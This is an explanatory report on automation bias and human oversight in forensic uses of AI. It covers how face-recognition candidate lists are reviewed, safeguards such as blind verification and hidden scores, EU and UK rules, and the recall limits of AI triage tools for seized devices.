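Experience doesn't seem to protect analysts much from bias. According to Stewart and Kukucka, only one study had directly compared experts and novices. In it, irrelevant information swayed experienced crime scene investigators and students equally at a mock crime scene. This doesn't show that face examiners are just as open to bias as the public, but there is little reason to think that a training course would protect them.

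### Recommending an answer or presenting evidence

Automation bias may depend partly on how a system presents its help. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared systems that recommend an answer with systems that let the user explore evidence for and against a hypothesis. They introduce the idea with two imaginary forensic analysts, but their experiment used word puzzles. The 290 participants saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. The computer's recommendations were right 70 per cent of the time.

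One group worked alone. Three groups got a recommendation, one with nothing else, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group got evidence and signs of uncertainty but no recommendation.

Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, but the errors were different. People who got a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people who worked alone. Their criterion was lower by 0.19 with the recommendation alone and by 0.34 when an explanation came with it. If the same thing happened with faces, reviewers would miss fewer culprits but accuse more innocent people, and a force that monitored only overall accuracy wouldn't notice the change.

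People who got evidence without a recommendation had a criterion only 0.09 lower than people who worked alone, which could be due to chance. But their criterion also differed by only about 0.10 from that of people who got a plain recommendation, so the benefit of presenting evidence is less certain than the harm from recommending an answer. People who got evidence also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle instead of 28.9.

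Participants who got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds further between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles. Knowledge of the task had no effect on people's thresholds, and Benk and Miller also conclude from this that expertise gives no protection. But their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about trained face examiners.

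The result is still relevant because a ranked candidate list is a recommendation. Adding an explanation, such as a heat map of the areas where two faces look alike, might make a reviewer more willing to accept a candidate without making the reviewer better at comparing faces.

### Safeguards in the order of the work

Stewart and Kukucka recommend an expanded version of linear sequential unmasking, meant for all kinds of expert decisions. The analyst avoids irrelevant information. The analyst sees relevant information that could cause bias as late as possible and in the smallest useful amount, and documents it. For the man at the till, this means controlling what the reviewer sees at each stage.

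Before opening the candidate list, the reviewer studies the still and writes down which features are visible and which are not. Suppose there is a dark patch on the man's cheek that could be a mole or a shadow. If the reviewer has already seen a candidate with a mole there, the patch will look like a mole. An earlier note, "mark on right cheek, possibly shadow", makes it harder for the reviewer to count the patch as a point of agreement.

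In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe a fingerprint service where examiners finish analysing a mark before they see any print from the database. They warn that examiners who start from the clear print tend to find its details in the unclear mark. An examiner comparing a blurred still with a sharp custody photograph could make the same mistake. The safeguard is sensible for faces too, although none of the face experiments described here tested it. It also takes time. An examiner preparing a court report can describe every feature, but a reviewer with 40 lists to check may manage only a line or two.

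The reviewer also needs protection from irrelevant details of the case. A colleague can read the investigator's request and pass on only what the comparison requires. That includes the date of each photograph, because faces age, but not the candidate's record or address, or what a witness said. In the fingerprint system that Gibb and Riemen describe, examiners can't see names or other irrelevant information about the candidates.

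Some direct evidence for withholding these details comes from experiments with faces. Besides their own experiment, Stewart and Kukucka cite one in which mock investigators compared four suspects with a computer-made picture of the culprit. The participants thought the suspect whom two eyewitnesses had supposedly identified looked most like the picture, although the researchers had chosen him at random. These experiments show that the information does harm, but not how much a police unit would gain by removing it, since colleagues may still talk about the case.

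Withholding case details means the reviewer could spend time on a candidate who was in prison on the day of the theft. The investigator can easily rule him out afterwards, and the comparison will still be independent of the case.

When the list opens, the screen should not show scores, a "match" label or a green border. Carragher and Hancock found that adding a similarity value to the system's "same" or "different" answer did not significantly change people's accuracy, so removing only the number might achieve little. Kokje and colleagues mention a study by Mueller and colleagues in which yes-or-no answers biased people more than similarity ratings did.

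Howard's experiment and the one using random scores provide some evidence for hiding the score in face matching, although neither tested this on a police candidate list. Hiding the score also doesn't conceal that the software chose every face on the screen. To keep reviewers from simply choosing the most similar face, Stewart and Kukucka suggest reminding them that the culprit may not be among the candidates and showing the candidates one at a time. Both ideas come from research on eyewitness line-ups.

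The software should then shuffle the list, because the order reveals the ranking even without the scores. The evidence that order matters comes from the fingerprint study. The Australian passport experiment used shuffled lists but didn't compare them with ranked ones. Gibb and Riemen say their fingerprint service was only considering removing the scores and shuffling the lists, and that the idea needed more research.

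Shuffling the candidate list slows the reviewer down. With a good probe image, the right person usually ranks first, so a reviewer with a ranked list of 50 can find him at once. With a shuffled list, the reviewer has to look through about half of the faces on average. But ranking saves time only if the person is on the list. Most searches in Scotland produce no lead, so reviewers there probably have to go through most lists to the end anyway. A shorter list would reduce the delay, and Carragher and Hancock cite work in which both novices and professionals made more errors as lists grew longer.

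If the reviewer accepts a candidate, a second analyst should judge the faces without knowing the first one's decision, a practice called blind verification. It fails if reviewers send only the candidates they have accepted, because the second analyst then knows what they decided. The second analyst should get the whole list in a new order, or a mixture of accepted and rejected candidates, and should record a decision before the two of them talk.

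Blind verification is mostly borrowed from other forensic fields. Hefetz blames the wrongful identification of Brandon Mayfield partly on its absence. For faces, the closest evidence is Howard's finding that a decision attributed to a human sways people as much as one attributed to a computer.

Untrained volunteers accepted 21 per cent of the different-person pairs that had passed the strictest threshold band, and 67 per cent of same-person pairs. If two such people made independent errors and both had to accept a candidate, they would accept roughly 4 per cent of the wrong faces and 45 per cent of the right ones. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance would rise from about 3 with one person to about 10 with two, but the police would lose more correct leads. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a good lookalike tends to fool both people.

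Reviewers could also get lists that include people who can't be guilty, such as someone who died before the theft. Stewart and Kukucka suggest this because an ordinary candidate list has no answer that is known to be wrong. How often reviewers choose these people would give the force some idea of how often they mistakenly accept other candidates. This idea, too, comes from other kinds of forensic comparison.

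### Using the score after the judgement

Hiding the score seems wasteful because it leaves the reviewer with less information than the force has. Good software is more accurate than most people, and a candidate who scored 0.91 is more likely to be the right person than one who scored 0.62.

But the score only has to stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Afterwards, the force can show it to the reviewer or combine it with the judgement by formula. If the reviewer sees the score first, the judgement already partly reflects it, and a formula that then adds the score counts it twice, as happened with the criminal record in the calculation above.

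Stewart and Kukucka would let the reviewer see the score at this stage and change the decision, provided the change is recorded. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested a similar procedure in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 participants looked at each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the decision of a simulated system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their answers.

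Average accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, still well below the system's own. People changed their answer to agree with the system on 16 per cent of the pairs it got right and 18 per cent of the pairs it got wrong, which suggests they could hardly tell its good advice from its bad. Their doubt about their first answer mattered more than whether the system was right. When the system was wrong, people who had described their first answer as a guess switched to the wrong answer on 33 per cent of pairs, compared with 6.7 per cent for those who had been definite. Unlike a police reviewer, they couldn't look at the faces again before changing their minds, so these figures may overstate the problem.

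The system can therefore still sway people who record a decision before seeing its answer, but the record lets a supervisor tell when a hesitant "no" became a confident "yes".

Delaying the advice also has a drawback. Kokje's experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared advice shown together with the faces, advice that people had to request, and advice that appeared only when it contradicted their first answer. Delayed, selective advice made people less likely to follow the system's errors, but they also ignored its correct advice more often, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Delayed advice may still suit a force that worries most about accusing innocent people if it mainly prevents false matches, but the overall figures don't show whether it does.

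If a formula combines the reviewer's judgement with the algorithm's score, the reviewer doesn't have to decide how much the score should count. Combining independent judgements with the scores can improve on either alone if the person is nearly as accurate as the software. *Fusing ChatGPT and human decisions in unfamiliar face matching* (Kramer, 2025) reports gains over individuals working alone. The formula's weights should come from tests on the same kinds of images and lookalikes that a laboratory needs for a likelihood ratio.

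Averaging the software's score with the reviewer's might also leave a candidate on the list whom the reviewer has confidently rejected, for example when the software gives a very high score to two people who are plainly of different sexes. Carragher and Hancock say that any such arrangement must let the human operator flag the system's egregious errors. The reviewer should be able to remove that candidate whatever the combined score, and give the reason in writing.

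## Dividing decisions between the system, the analyst and the investigator

The work is safer if each role has its own decision to make, with written limits on what people in that role may see and claim. A reviewer who can remove a candidate from a search, whatever the candidate's score, isn't necessarily the right person to decide that the candidate is a thief. The investigator who can arrest him is seldom the best person to compare his face with a blurred still.

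### Four roles and their limits

Guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a body of specialists in comparing faces, distinguishes reviewers from examiners. OSAC, an American organisation that proposes forensic standards and draws on FISWG's work, explains the distinction in two drafts. OSAC's *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021) separates the two roles by purpose and rigour. A reviewer generally produces a lead, while an examiner reaches a conclusion, often for a court. Assessors, who fill a third role, make quick checks at a border or in the street, usually with good images.

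The guide lets one person do several of these tasks, but that would be unwise within a single case. A reviewer who picked the man at the till from a list and later wrote the court report on him would be checking their own judgement.

The table adds the software and the investigator to these roles, along with the safeguards against bias described above.

| Role | Decides | Works from | Records | Off limits |
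|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Order of the candidates | Probe image, gallery and threshold | Software version, settings, full list and scores | A "match" label or a percentage |
| Reviewer | Whether to pass on a lead or none | The faces and the dates of the photographs; scores only after judging | Features noted before opening the list, a judgement on each candidate, any later change | "We have identified him" |
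| Examiner | How strongly the images support one person over two | The images and how the cameras took them | Every step of the comparison, and the second examiner's opinion | "He is the man in the still" |
| Investigator | What to do about a lead | Everything, including the analysts' doubts | Reasons for acting, and the evidence apart from the face | "The software proved it was him" |

The software has the smallest part. It ranks faces, but a person chose the threshold and the length of the list, and the police force should be able to name that person.

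A reviewer can start making decisions before the search. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department policy *Investigative Searches* allows only trained facial reviewers to run investigative searches, and has them first judge whether the probe image is good enough. The wording of the hand-over to the investigator also matters. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* describes a result as an investigative lead only, not a positive identification, and leaves any connection with the crime to further investigation. For the man at the till, a note that tells the investigator much more than the word "match" might read: "Candidate 7 resembles the man in hairline and jaw. The still is too blurred to compare the ears. A second reviewer disagreed."

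If the suspect was found through a face search, the reference population has to consist of lookalikes, so somebody has to know about the search. But an examiner who knows about it may guess that the software rated the suspect highly. A colleague could withhold this information from the examiner and use it only when converting the examiner's recorded judgement into a likelihood ratio.

OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison Overview and Methodology Guidelines* (2021) calls for examiners to document the whole comparison and for a second examiner to check it independently. The draft is inconsistent about this check, which one passage calls for in some cases and another in all. It also bans photo-anthropometry, so examiners shouldn't support an opinion with distances or angles measured on a face in a photograph, such as the distance between the suspect's eyes. These measurements depend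 on the lens, the camera's distance and the turn of the head.

A laboratory that uses comparison software also has to limit its own choices. *Forensic Facial Recognition Risk Management Workflow for Law Enforcement* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Unzueta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that laboratories prepare a method, validate it, and only then apply it to a case. Following that order makes it harder to choose a method just because it gives the answer someone wanted.

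The investigator sees the most of the case and should be the least involved in comparing the faces. The US Department of Justice advises police to use a candidate only as a lead, not as the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. It also advises them to look through the top candidates before focusing on one.

### Checking in sequence and judging independently

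In an ordinary police search, the software proposes candidates, and the reviewer accepts or rejects them but can't add a person the software missed.

Earlier figures allow a rough estimate of what this achieves. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches with a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false positive identification rate of 17 per cent, and each search returns at most one candidate. Suppose also that its reviewers accept 67 per cent of the right faces and 21 per cent of the wrong ones, as the untrained volunteers did with the hardest false matches.

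| Leads from 1,000 searches | One person in ten is in the gallery | Half are in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Right, software alone | 99 | 495 |
| Wrong, software alone | 153 | 85 |
| Right, after review | 66 | 332 |
| Wrong, after review | 32 | 18 |

When one person in ten is in the gallery, the reviewers stop 121 wrong leads and lose 33 right ones, so they prevent far more mistakes than they cause. When half are in the gallery, they stop 67 wrong leads and lose 163 right ones. The force then makes more mistakes with its reviewers than without them, but it sends investigators after 18 wrong people instead of 85. Review is still worthwhile if pursuing the wrong person is more than about 2.4 times (163 divided by 67) as bad as missing the right one.

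Able, well-trained reviewers should do better than these volunteers, and a stricter threshold would also change the software's figures. There is little evidence on how the two kinds of error combine in real work. Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) list this as an open question in their study for the research organisation RAND, *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*. White and colleagues told Parliament that tests of the whole system, including the people, were rare.

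The alternative is for the reviewer to judge the faces without seeing any scores, and for a formula to combine that judgement with the software's. A rejection then lowers the odds that the candidate is the right person, but doesn't automatically remove him:

odds after review = odds before review × likelihood ratio of the reviewer's answer

For the reviewers in the example, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.33 / 0.79, or about 0.42. If half of the people searched for are in the gallery, a returned candidate starts with odds of about 5.8 to 1 of being the right man. A rejection reduces these to about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71 per cent, so a reviewer with a veto would discard a candidate who was still probably the right man. If only one person in ten is in the gallery, a rejection reduces the probability from 39 to 21 per cent, and dropping the candidate makes much more sense.

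White and colleagues favour pooling the judgements of several people and algorithms, and the experiments on averaging support this when the people are accurate enough. In a face search, though, the judgements can never be fully independent, because the software chose every face the reviewer sees. The likelihood ratio for the reviewer's answer must therefore come from tests on lookalikes, since ordinary test pairs would overstate the reviewer's ability to spot wrong candidates.

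A formula also makes responsibility less clear. If it forwards a candidate whom the reviewer rejected, the reviewer can hardly be held responsible for the lead, and the person who set the weights has never seen the case.

One compromise is to use the combined result to decide which faces need another look. The work goes on as usual when the reviewer and the software agree, but if they strongly disagree, another analyst judges the faces without knowing either answer. This keeps a person responsible for each lead and prevents one hesitant reviewer from discarding a very strong candidate. It would take extra time, and the face experiments described above did not test it.

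### What being in charge requires

A police force can have a person review matches at the end of the process and still effectively leave the decision to the software. Reviewers need to be able to reject every candidate as often as the faces justify it, without having to explain a rejection more fully than an acceptance. In Scotland, only about one search in 67 produced a lead, so judging reviewers there by the number of leads they found would reward them for accepting lookalikes.

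They also need time, though probably less than managers fear. UK police make more than 300,000 search requests a year. If every request produced a list of 50 faces and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each face, the reviews would take about 42,000 hours, roughly the working year of 25 people. A second, blind review of every list would need another 25 people. Preparing images and writing notes would add to this, but spread across the 43 forces in England and Wales alone, the extra staff needed would be few.

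Ability has to be proven by testing, because experience and confidence are poor guides to it. OSAC recommends aptitude tests before people are hired or start training, more tests during training, and then a period of supervised casework. It sets the same standard for reviewers as for examiners, including continued testing after they qualify, except that it requires less of reviewers in presenting evidence to a court. Its roles do not include investigators, although they have to understand how much weight to give a reviewer's lead.

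White and colleagues also recommend that each organisation test its own software and staff with images like those in its cases, instead of relying on the vendor's figures. They want specialists within the organisation to be accountable for the whole process, from the algorithm to the tasks people do. An organisation that budgets only for the software will have no money for these measures.

The file should record each analyst's first judgement and any change made after seeing the score or talking to a colleague. If it contains only the final decision, a supervisor can't tell whether two reviewers agreed at once or one persuaded the other. With the fuller record, a supervisor could then check how often reviewers reject the top candidate. If they almost never do, even though many of the people searched for are probably not in the gallery, they are approving the software's answers instead of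 checking them.

Defendants also have an interest in these records. Peterson and colleagues are concerned that police who don't disclose a face search may withhold evidence that helps the defence. If one reviewer rejected the man at the till before another accepted him, his lawyer would want to know.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act classes facial recognition for identifying people as high-risk and makes some of these conditions a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. The last requirement may not achieve much on its own, since volunteers followed wrong labels even when researchers told them to ignore the labels.

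The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the category that covers face searches. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. On a plain reading, a high similarity score does not make up for a missing confirmation.

Two people can check a match "separately" without checking it blind, however. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. Two colleagues could therefore look at the same top candidate and score, and both press "confirm". A large exception also covers systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate.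 The rule may therefore apply to police in some EU countries but not others.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the police as users of the system. They must assign oversight to competent, trained people who have the authority and support to do it. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Many criminal cases last longer than that, so a force that deletes its logs after six months may have no logs to show the defence.

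Paragraph 10 of the same article requires the police to get authorisation for a targeted search of recorded material for someone suspected or convicted of an offence. The authorisation must come from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. The police must ask for it beforehand or within 48 hours. If it is refused, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

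The police don't need this authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The first search for the man at the till would probably be exempt, because the recording shows him taking the money. If the police then had his name and wanted to search footage from every railway station in the city for him, they would probably need authorisation.

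Even without authorisation, each search has to be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and the police must document it in the case file. They may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output. The article doesn't specify how much a person has to add before a decision is no longer based "solely" on that output. A reviewer who approves the top candidate at a glance, for example, adds almost nothing to the decision to arrest that candidate. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the civil liberties organisation Statewatch calls the Act's safeguards vague at best and easy to circumvent at worst.

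An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that leaves an older system unchanged could therefore have until 2030, unless national law is stricter.

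### The UK position

The Act does not bind police in the UK, where no statute deals specifically with face searches. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, traces how forces came to rely on their own policies. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the safeguards were inadequate, but it accepted that a force's policy could in principle provide the legal basis. In April 2026 a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition failed. Officers had stopped one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, after the system misidentified him as his brother.

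The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, as White and colleagues quote it, calls for human intervention before any decision that affects a person adversely. Licensed operators search the national database. Neither arrangement sets a minimum review time per list or guarantees that a second person will judge the faces blind.

On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced the government's plans for a new law. The plans followed a consultation that drew 13,845 responses, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. The law would give the police specific powers and obligations, and require them to justify their use of the technology against set criteria. A single independent body would take over the work of the existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce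 standards. Biometric Update reports that the body could also pause deployments, and that a new code of practice would accompany the law.

How the law would divide decisions between software and people is still unsettled. In their response, *Government consultation on a new legal framework*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues argued that human operators must remain the ultimate decision-makers and must not lose their skills by relying too heavily on algorithms. They warned against officers becoming the "long arm of the algorithm". The Stack, a technology news site, reported that William Webster, the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, also wanted human judgement to remain authoritative. After the government published its plans, he asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which only in the code, and what meaningful oversight would look like in practice, according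 to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*.

Whether the rules are set in statute or in a code of practice affects what happens when a reviewer has no time to review. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that took part in the failed court challenge, objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability if the police breach them. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that it is one of 12 groups that want a judge or an independent authority to approve each live deployment, and want similar limits on retrospective searches. Such approval would restrict which searches take place, but a judge who authorises a search doesn't check the faces it returns.

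### Whether the human should have the last word

When the images are good, it is doubtful that a human decision makes an identification safer, though the European rules and the British guidance both assume it does. The best algorithms now outperform most people at comparing faces. In the example above, where half of the people were in the gallery, the reviewers roughly doubled the total number of errors. They reduced the number of wrong people the force pursued from 85 to 18, but increased the number of right people it missed from five to 168.

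A veto can also shift blame from managers to the reviewer. A reviewer who has gone through 40 lists will find it hard to spot one very good lookalike, but if the police arrest the lookalike, the reviewer's name is in the file. The managers who set the threshold and the workload can say that a trained person made the decision.

The usual reply is that a person can be held accountable. A person can explain a decision to a court, face discipline for carelessness and be told to reconsider. These are good reasons for someone to answer for each search, but that person doesn't have to be the one who compares the faces. The head of the unit could answer for the software, the threshold and the staffing, as a laboratory director answers for a machine whose results nobody checks by eye. Holding reviewers to account for errors they had no realistic chance of catching would be unfair and wouldn't reduce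 errors.

People may also notice things that the software ignores, such as a scar that distinguishes two brothers. But stills from a shop's ceiling camera seldom show such details clearly, and we don't know how often noticing one leads a person to correct the software. This argument for human review is stronger for an examiner with sharp images and several days than for a reviewer with a long list of candidates.

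A third defence of the human veto is that forensic images are often poor. White and colleagues wrote in 2021 that standard tests of algorithms underestimate the errors in most forensic work, because the test photographs are better, the galleries are often smaller and the people in them face the camera. Algorithms have since improved, but a high score on passport photographs still doesn't show that software can handle a dim, half-turned face. People don't handle poor images well either, and untrained volunteers did worse than an algorithm on all but the tiniest faces. Trained examiners, however, tend to become less certain as images get worse. That is a good reason to let an analyst refuse an image, but it doesn't show that the analyst should overrule the software on an image good enough to search.

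None of these replies shows that people are better than software at judging whether two faces match. The case for a human decision is stronger when the police are deciding what to do next. An investigator can look for evidence that the software doesn't have, such as an alibi, and an arrest has consequences that a similarity score doesn't reflect. But this argument holds only if the investigator does look for other evidence, and inspectors have found that some investigators don't.

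How much power an analyst should have to veto a face match depends on the case. After a shop theft, a force can reasonably let one analyst's rejection rule out a candidate, because a missed thief does limited harm and an innocent person avoids a police visit. When officers are looking for a murderer or an abducted child, missing the right person could be disastrous. In these cases, a rejected candidate with a very high score should go to a second analyst, and the investigator should be told about the first analyst's rejection.

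## Using AI to choose which seized files are examined first

When software chooses which files on a seized computer people open first, the most serious error is ranking a relevant file too low. Nobody opens that file, so no reviewer can notice the mistake. Ranking a harmless holiday photograph too high wastes only a few seconds of an analyst's time. In a face search, the most serious error is a wrong candidate, but a reviewer at least gets the chance to reject him.

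A missed file may show a child who is still in danger or contain the message that would clear the suspect. In evidence for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2025), Jake Moore, who spent ten years in Dorset Police's digital forensics unit, said that failing to locate data creates a greater risk of a miscarriage of justice than misinterpreting it. He was talking about encryption and the dark web, but a file ranked so low that nobody examines it is also missing from the case.

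### Hashes, classifiers and models that describe scenes

An ordinary hash finds only exact copies of a known file, since changing one pixel changes the hash. A perceptual hash depends on how a picture looks, so a resized or lightly edited copy gets a similar hash. *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, gives PhotoDNA as an example of a tool that finds altered abuse images this way. PhotoDNA's false positive rate is around one in 50 billion, according to *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), but that figure comes from private tests in which nobody was trying to fool the software.

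Even perceptual hashes only find pictures that somebody has already classified, and a photograph that the suspect took last week is in no database.

A laboratory can score unknown files with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a file is to be relevant. Some classifiers analyse the picture, and others use only the file's name and folder. As with a face search, someone has to choose a threshold.

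Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, can describe a photograph in a sentence, and an analyst can then search the descriptions for "knife" or "car". *VESSI* (2026) tested several openly available models for use in investigations. More specialised software can look for one particular object. *KnifeHunter* (2026), for example, provides a test collection for finding images of a given type of knife among many similar ones.

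*Detection of Hate and Threat in Digital Forensics* (2026) applied general image and text models to forensic-style evidence without training them for the task. Pictures alone were often ambiguous, but the accompanying text frequently made the intention clear. A tool that scores every file separately could therefore rank both a photograph of a kitchen knife and the message sent with it too low.

A triage tool can rank only the files it receives. Moore told the Lords that triage covers only data the user hasn't deleted, and that encryption can make it very hard to triage a phone within 24 hours. People also filter devices before any software runs. *Efforts to speed up police digital forensic analysis must be more efficient* (2020) reports that the forces in one study sent substantially fewer items to laboratories after they introduced triage. The University of Exeter said that senior officers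 in those forces managed triage on top of full caseloads, so they could easily miss things.

### What 95 per cent recall leaves unopened

Suppose a seized drive holds 200,000 files, of which 1,000 are relevant. A triage tool flags 10,000 files, including 950 of the relevant ones, so its recall (the share of relevant files it flags) is 95 per cent.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
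| Put forward | 950 | 9,050 | 10,000 |
| Left unopened | 50 | 189,950 | 190,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

The tool's precision, the share of its selected files that are relevant, is only 9.5 per cent. This hardly matters, because at ten seconds per file an analyst could open the selection in about 28 hours, compared with about 556 hours for all the files. The problem is that an analyst who opened only the selection would miss 50 relevant files among the other 190,000.

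Accuracy, the share of all files that a tool sorts correctly, is a poor guide here. This tool's accuracy is about 95.5 per cent, but a tool that put forward no files would score 99.5 per cent, because 199,000 of the 200,000 files are irrelevant.

A tool built for another purpose may also have the wrong balance between recall and precision. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* discusses a system for detecting abusive accounts that had 95 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall. According to the paper, a large online platform would probably want about 99 per cent precision and accept even lower recall. That makes sense for a company that acts against the accounts it flags, but on the example drive, 50 per cent recall would leave 500 relevant files unopened.

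### Checking the discarded files

In a real case, nobody knows how many relevant files the drive holds, so the analyst can't calculate the tool's recall directly. But the analyst can open a random sample of the files the tool left out.

If a share r of those files is relevant, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include nothing relevant is about:

(1 − r)^n

If a fraction r of the discarded files is relevant, the chance that a random sample of n files contains none of them falls to 5 per cent when r is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An analyst who opens 300 discarded files and finds nothing relevant can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the discarded files are relevant. But 1 per cent of the 190,000 discarded files is 1,900, twice as many relevant files as the tool found.

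To put an upper bound of 50 on the number of relevant files missed, the analyst would have to open about 11,400 discarded files (3 × 190,000 / 50) and find nothing relevant in any of them.

| Discarded files opened, none relevant | Upper limit on missed files | Lowest recall consistent with this |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,900 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 570 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 190 | 83% |
| 11,400 | 50 | 95% |

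The largest sample would take about 32 hours to examine, slightly longer than the tool's whole selection, though examining both would still be far quicker than opening every file. The sample would probably also fail to show what the analyst hoped. If the tool had missed 50 files, a sample of 11,400 would contain about three of them on average, and finding even one would raise the upper limit on missed files to about 79. A sample of 300 would miss all 50 about 92 per cent of the time, so the analyst could conclude very little from finding none.

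The sample has to be random, and the analyst should fix its size in advance. Opening the files just below the threshold is worthwhile because it is more likely to turn up missed evidence, but it doesn't show how many relevant files are further down. The calculation also assumes that the analyst recognises every relevant file. If a tired analyst recognises only nine in ten, the limit of 1,900 rises to about 2,100.

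Larger cases make small samples even less informative. The average fraud case contains over four million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. If a tool discarded nearly all of them and a reviewer found nothing relevant in a sample of 300, the tool could still have missed about 40,000 relevant documents.

### Measured performance

*Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) tests a classifier that uses only file paths, which contain the names of files and folders. On hard drives not used for training, precision and recall were both above 90 per cent. The method spares researchers and analysts from handling the images. At a recall of 90 per cent, though, it would miss 100 relevant files on the example drive. It may also do worse on pictures that a suspect took himself, because phones give photographs meaningless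 names, and those pictures may be the most urgent to find.

*Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (2024) tested image classifiers. The best was 90.17 per cent accurate on pictures that people had sent to an online reporting service. A seized drive probably has a much smaller share of illegal images than the service's pictures. If the classifier made errors equally often on legal and illegal pictures, it would flag about 20,500 files from the example drive and miss about 98 relevant ones. Legal restrictions on access to this material meant that the researchers had to run their programs remotely on an isolated server, and they also make it hard for anyone else to check the result.

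Test collections can make tools look better than they are. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) examines tools that look for malicious software in a copy of a computer's memory. Researchers routinely report accuracies near 99 per cent for these tools, and the paper reproduces that figure on a public dataset. But such datasets have a balanced mix of clean and infected examples, unlike an examiner's caseload. In the paper's test of an ordinary set of triage rules, the rules often gave a supposedly clean machine the second-highest of four risk ratings.

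The training examples labelled clean may never have been checked. A police laboratory could create the same problem by training a classifier on old cases and labelling every unopened file as irrelevant. The classifier would then learn to miss the kinds of files that earlier analysts missed.

*AI-Assisted ISP and Chip-Off Forensic Framework for Damaged Android Devices* describes a program that searches the raw memory of phones for sections that might contain evidence. Its recall was 87 per cent and its precision 89 per cent on 15,000 sections from three phones not used in its training. The test data were synthetic, and the researchers call the figures a proof of concept because real damaged phones may have encrypted or corrupted memory.

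General-purpose models have had less rigorous tests. Farber (2025), in *AI as a decision support tool in forensic image analysis*, gave 30 crime-scene images from the internet to ChatGPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Ten retired Israeli forensic experts rated the models' descriptions from 1 to 10. The models took under two minutes per image, compared with about 42 minutes for the experts. Overall reliability averaged 7.4. The lowest rating, 7.1, was for identifying evidence, the ability most important for triage.

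Missed critical evidence accounted for 30 per cent of the errors that the experts recorded. In one picture, a model failed to note the significance of disturbed dust on a windowsill. The 30 per cent is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how much of the evidence in the pictures the models overlooked. The models date from April 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. One expert warned that investigators who start with the AI's account may let it bias their own. That warning still applies, and it describes the same automation bias seen in face matching.

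Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*. They had three language models write reports on two Android phones, broke the reports into 612 claims, and checked each claim against evidence that people had already reviewed. On one phone, each model reported all 27 facts it should have found. The other phone contained nothing reportable, but the models still made 65 claims about it, of which 38 were unsupported by the evidence and one contradicted it.

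Two phones are too few to estimate an error rate, and writing a report from selected evidence is easier than searching a whole device. But many seized devices contain nothing of interest, so a model that invents findings on them could cause a lot of wasted work. Checking an invented claim means going back through the data, which takes longer than dismissing an irrelevant photograph.

Some people use language models cautiously. In *Generative artificial intelligence in forensic science education*, Tarttelin Hernández, Haines and colleagues (2026) studied the written and recorded reflections of 20 students who had used Copilot at simulated crime scenes. The students relied on it less when a decision had serious consequences. But their teachers had told them to check everything and were grading the reflections, so this is weak evidence of how a busy police officer would behave.

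### Backlogs and exposure to abuse material

Even an imperfect tool may be better than the current delays, which leave some devices effectively unexamined. HMICFRS's 2022 *inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics* found over 25,000 devices waiting for examination. In February 2026 the Lords committee put the backlog at over 20,000, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog*.

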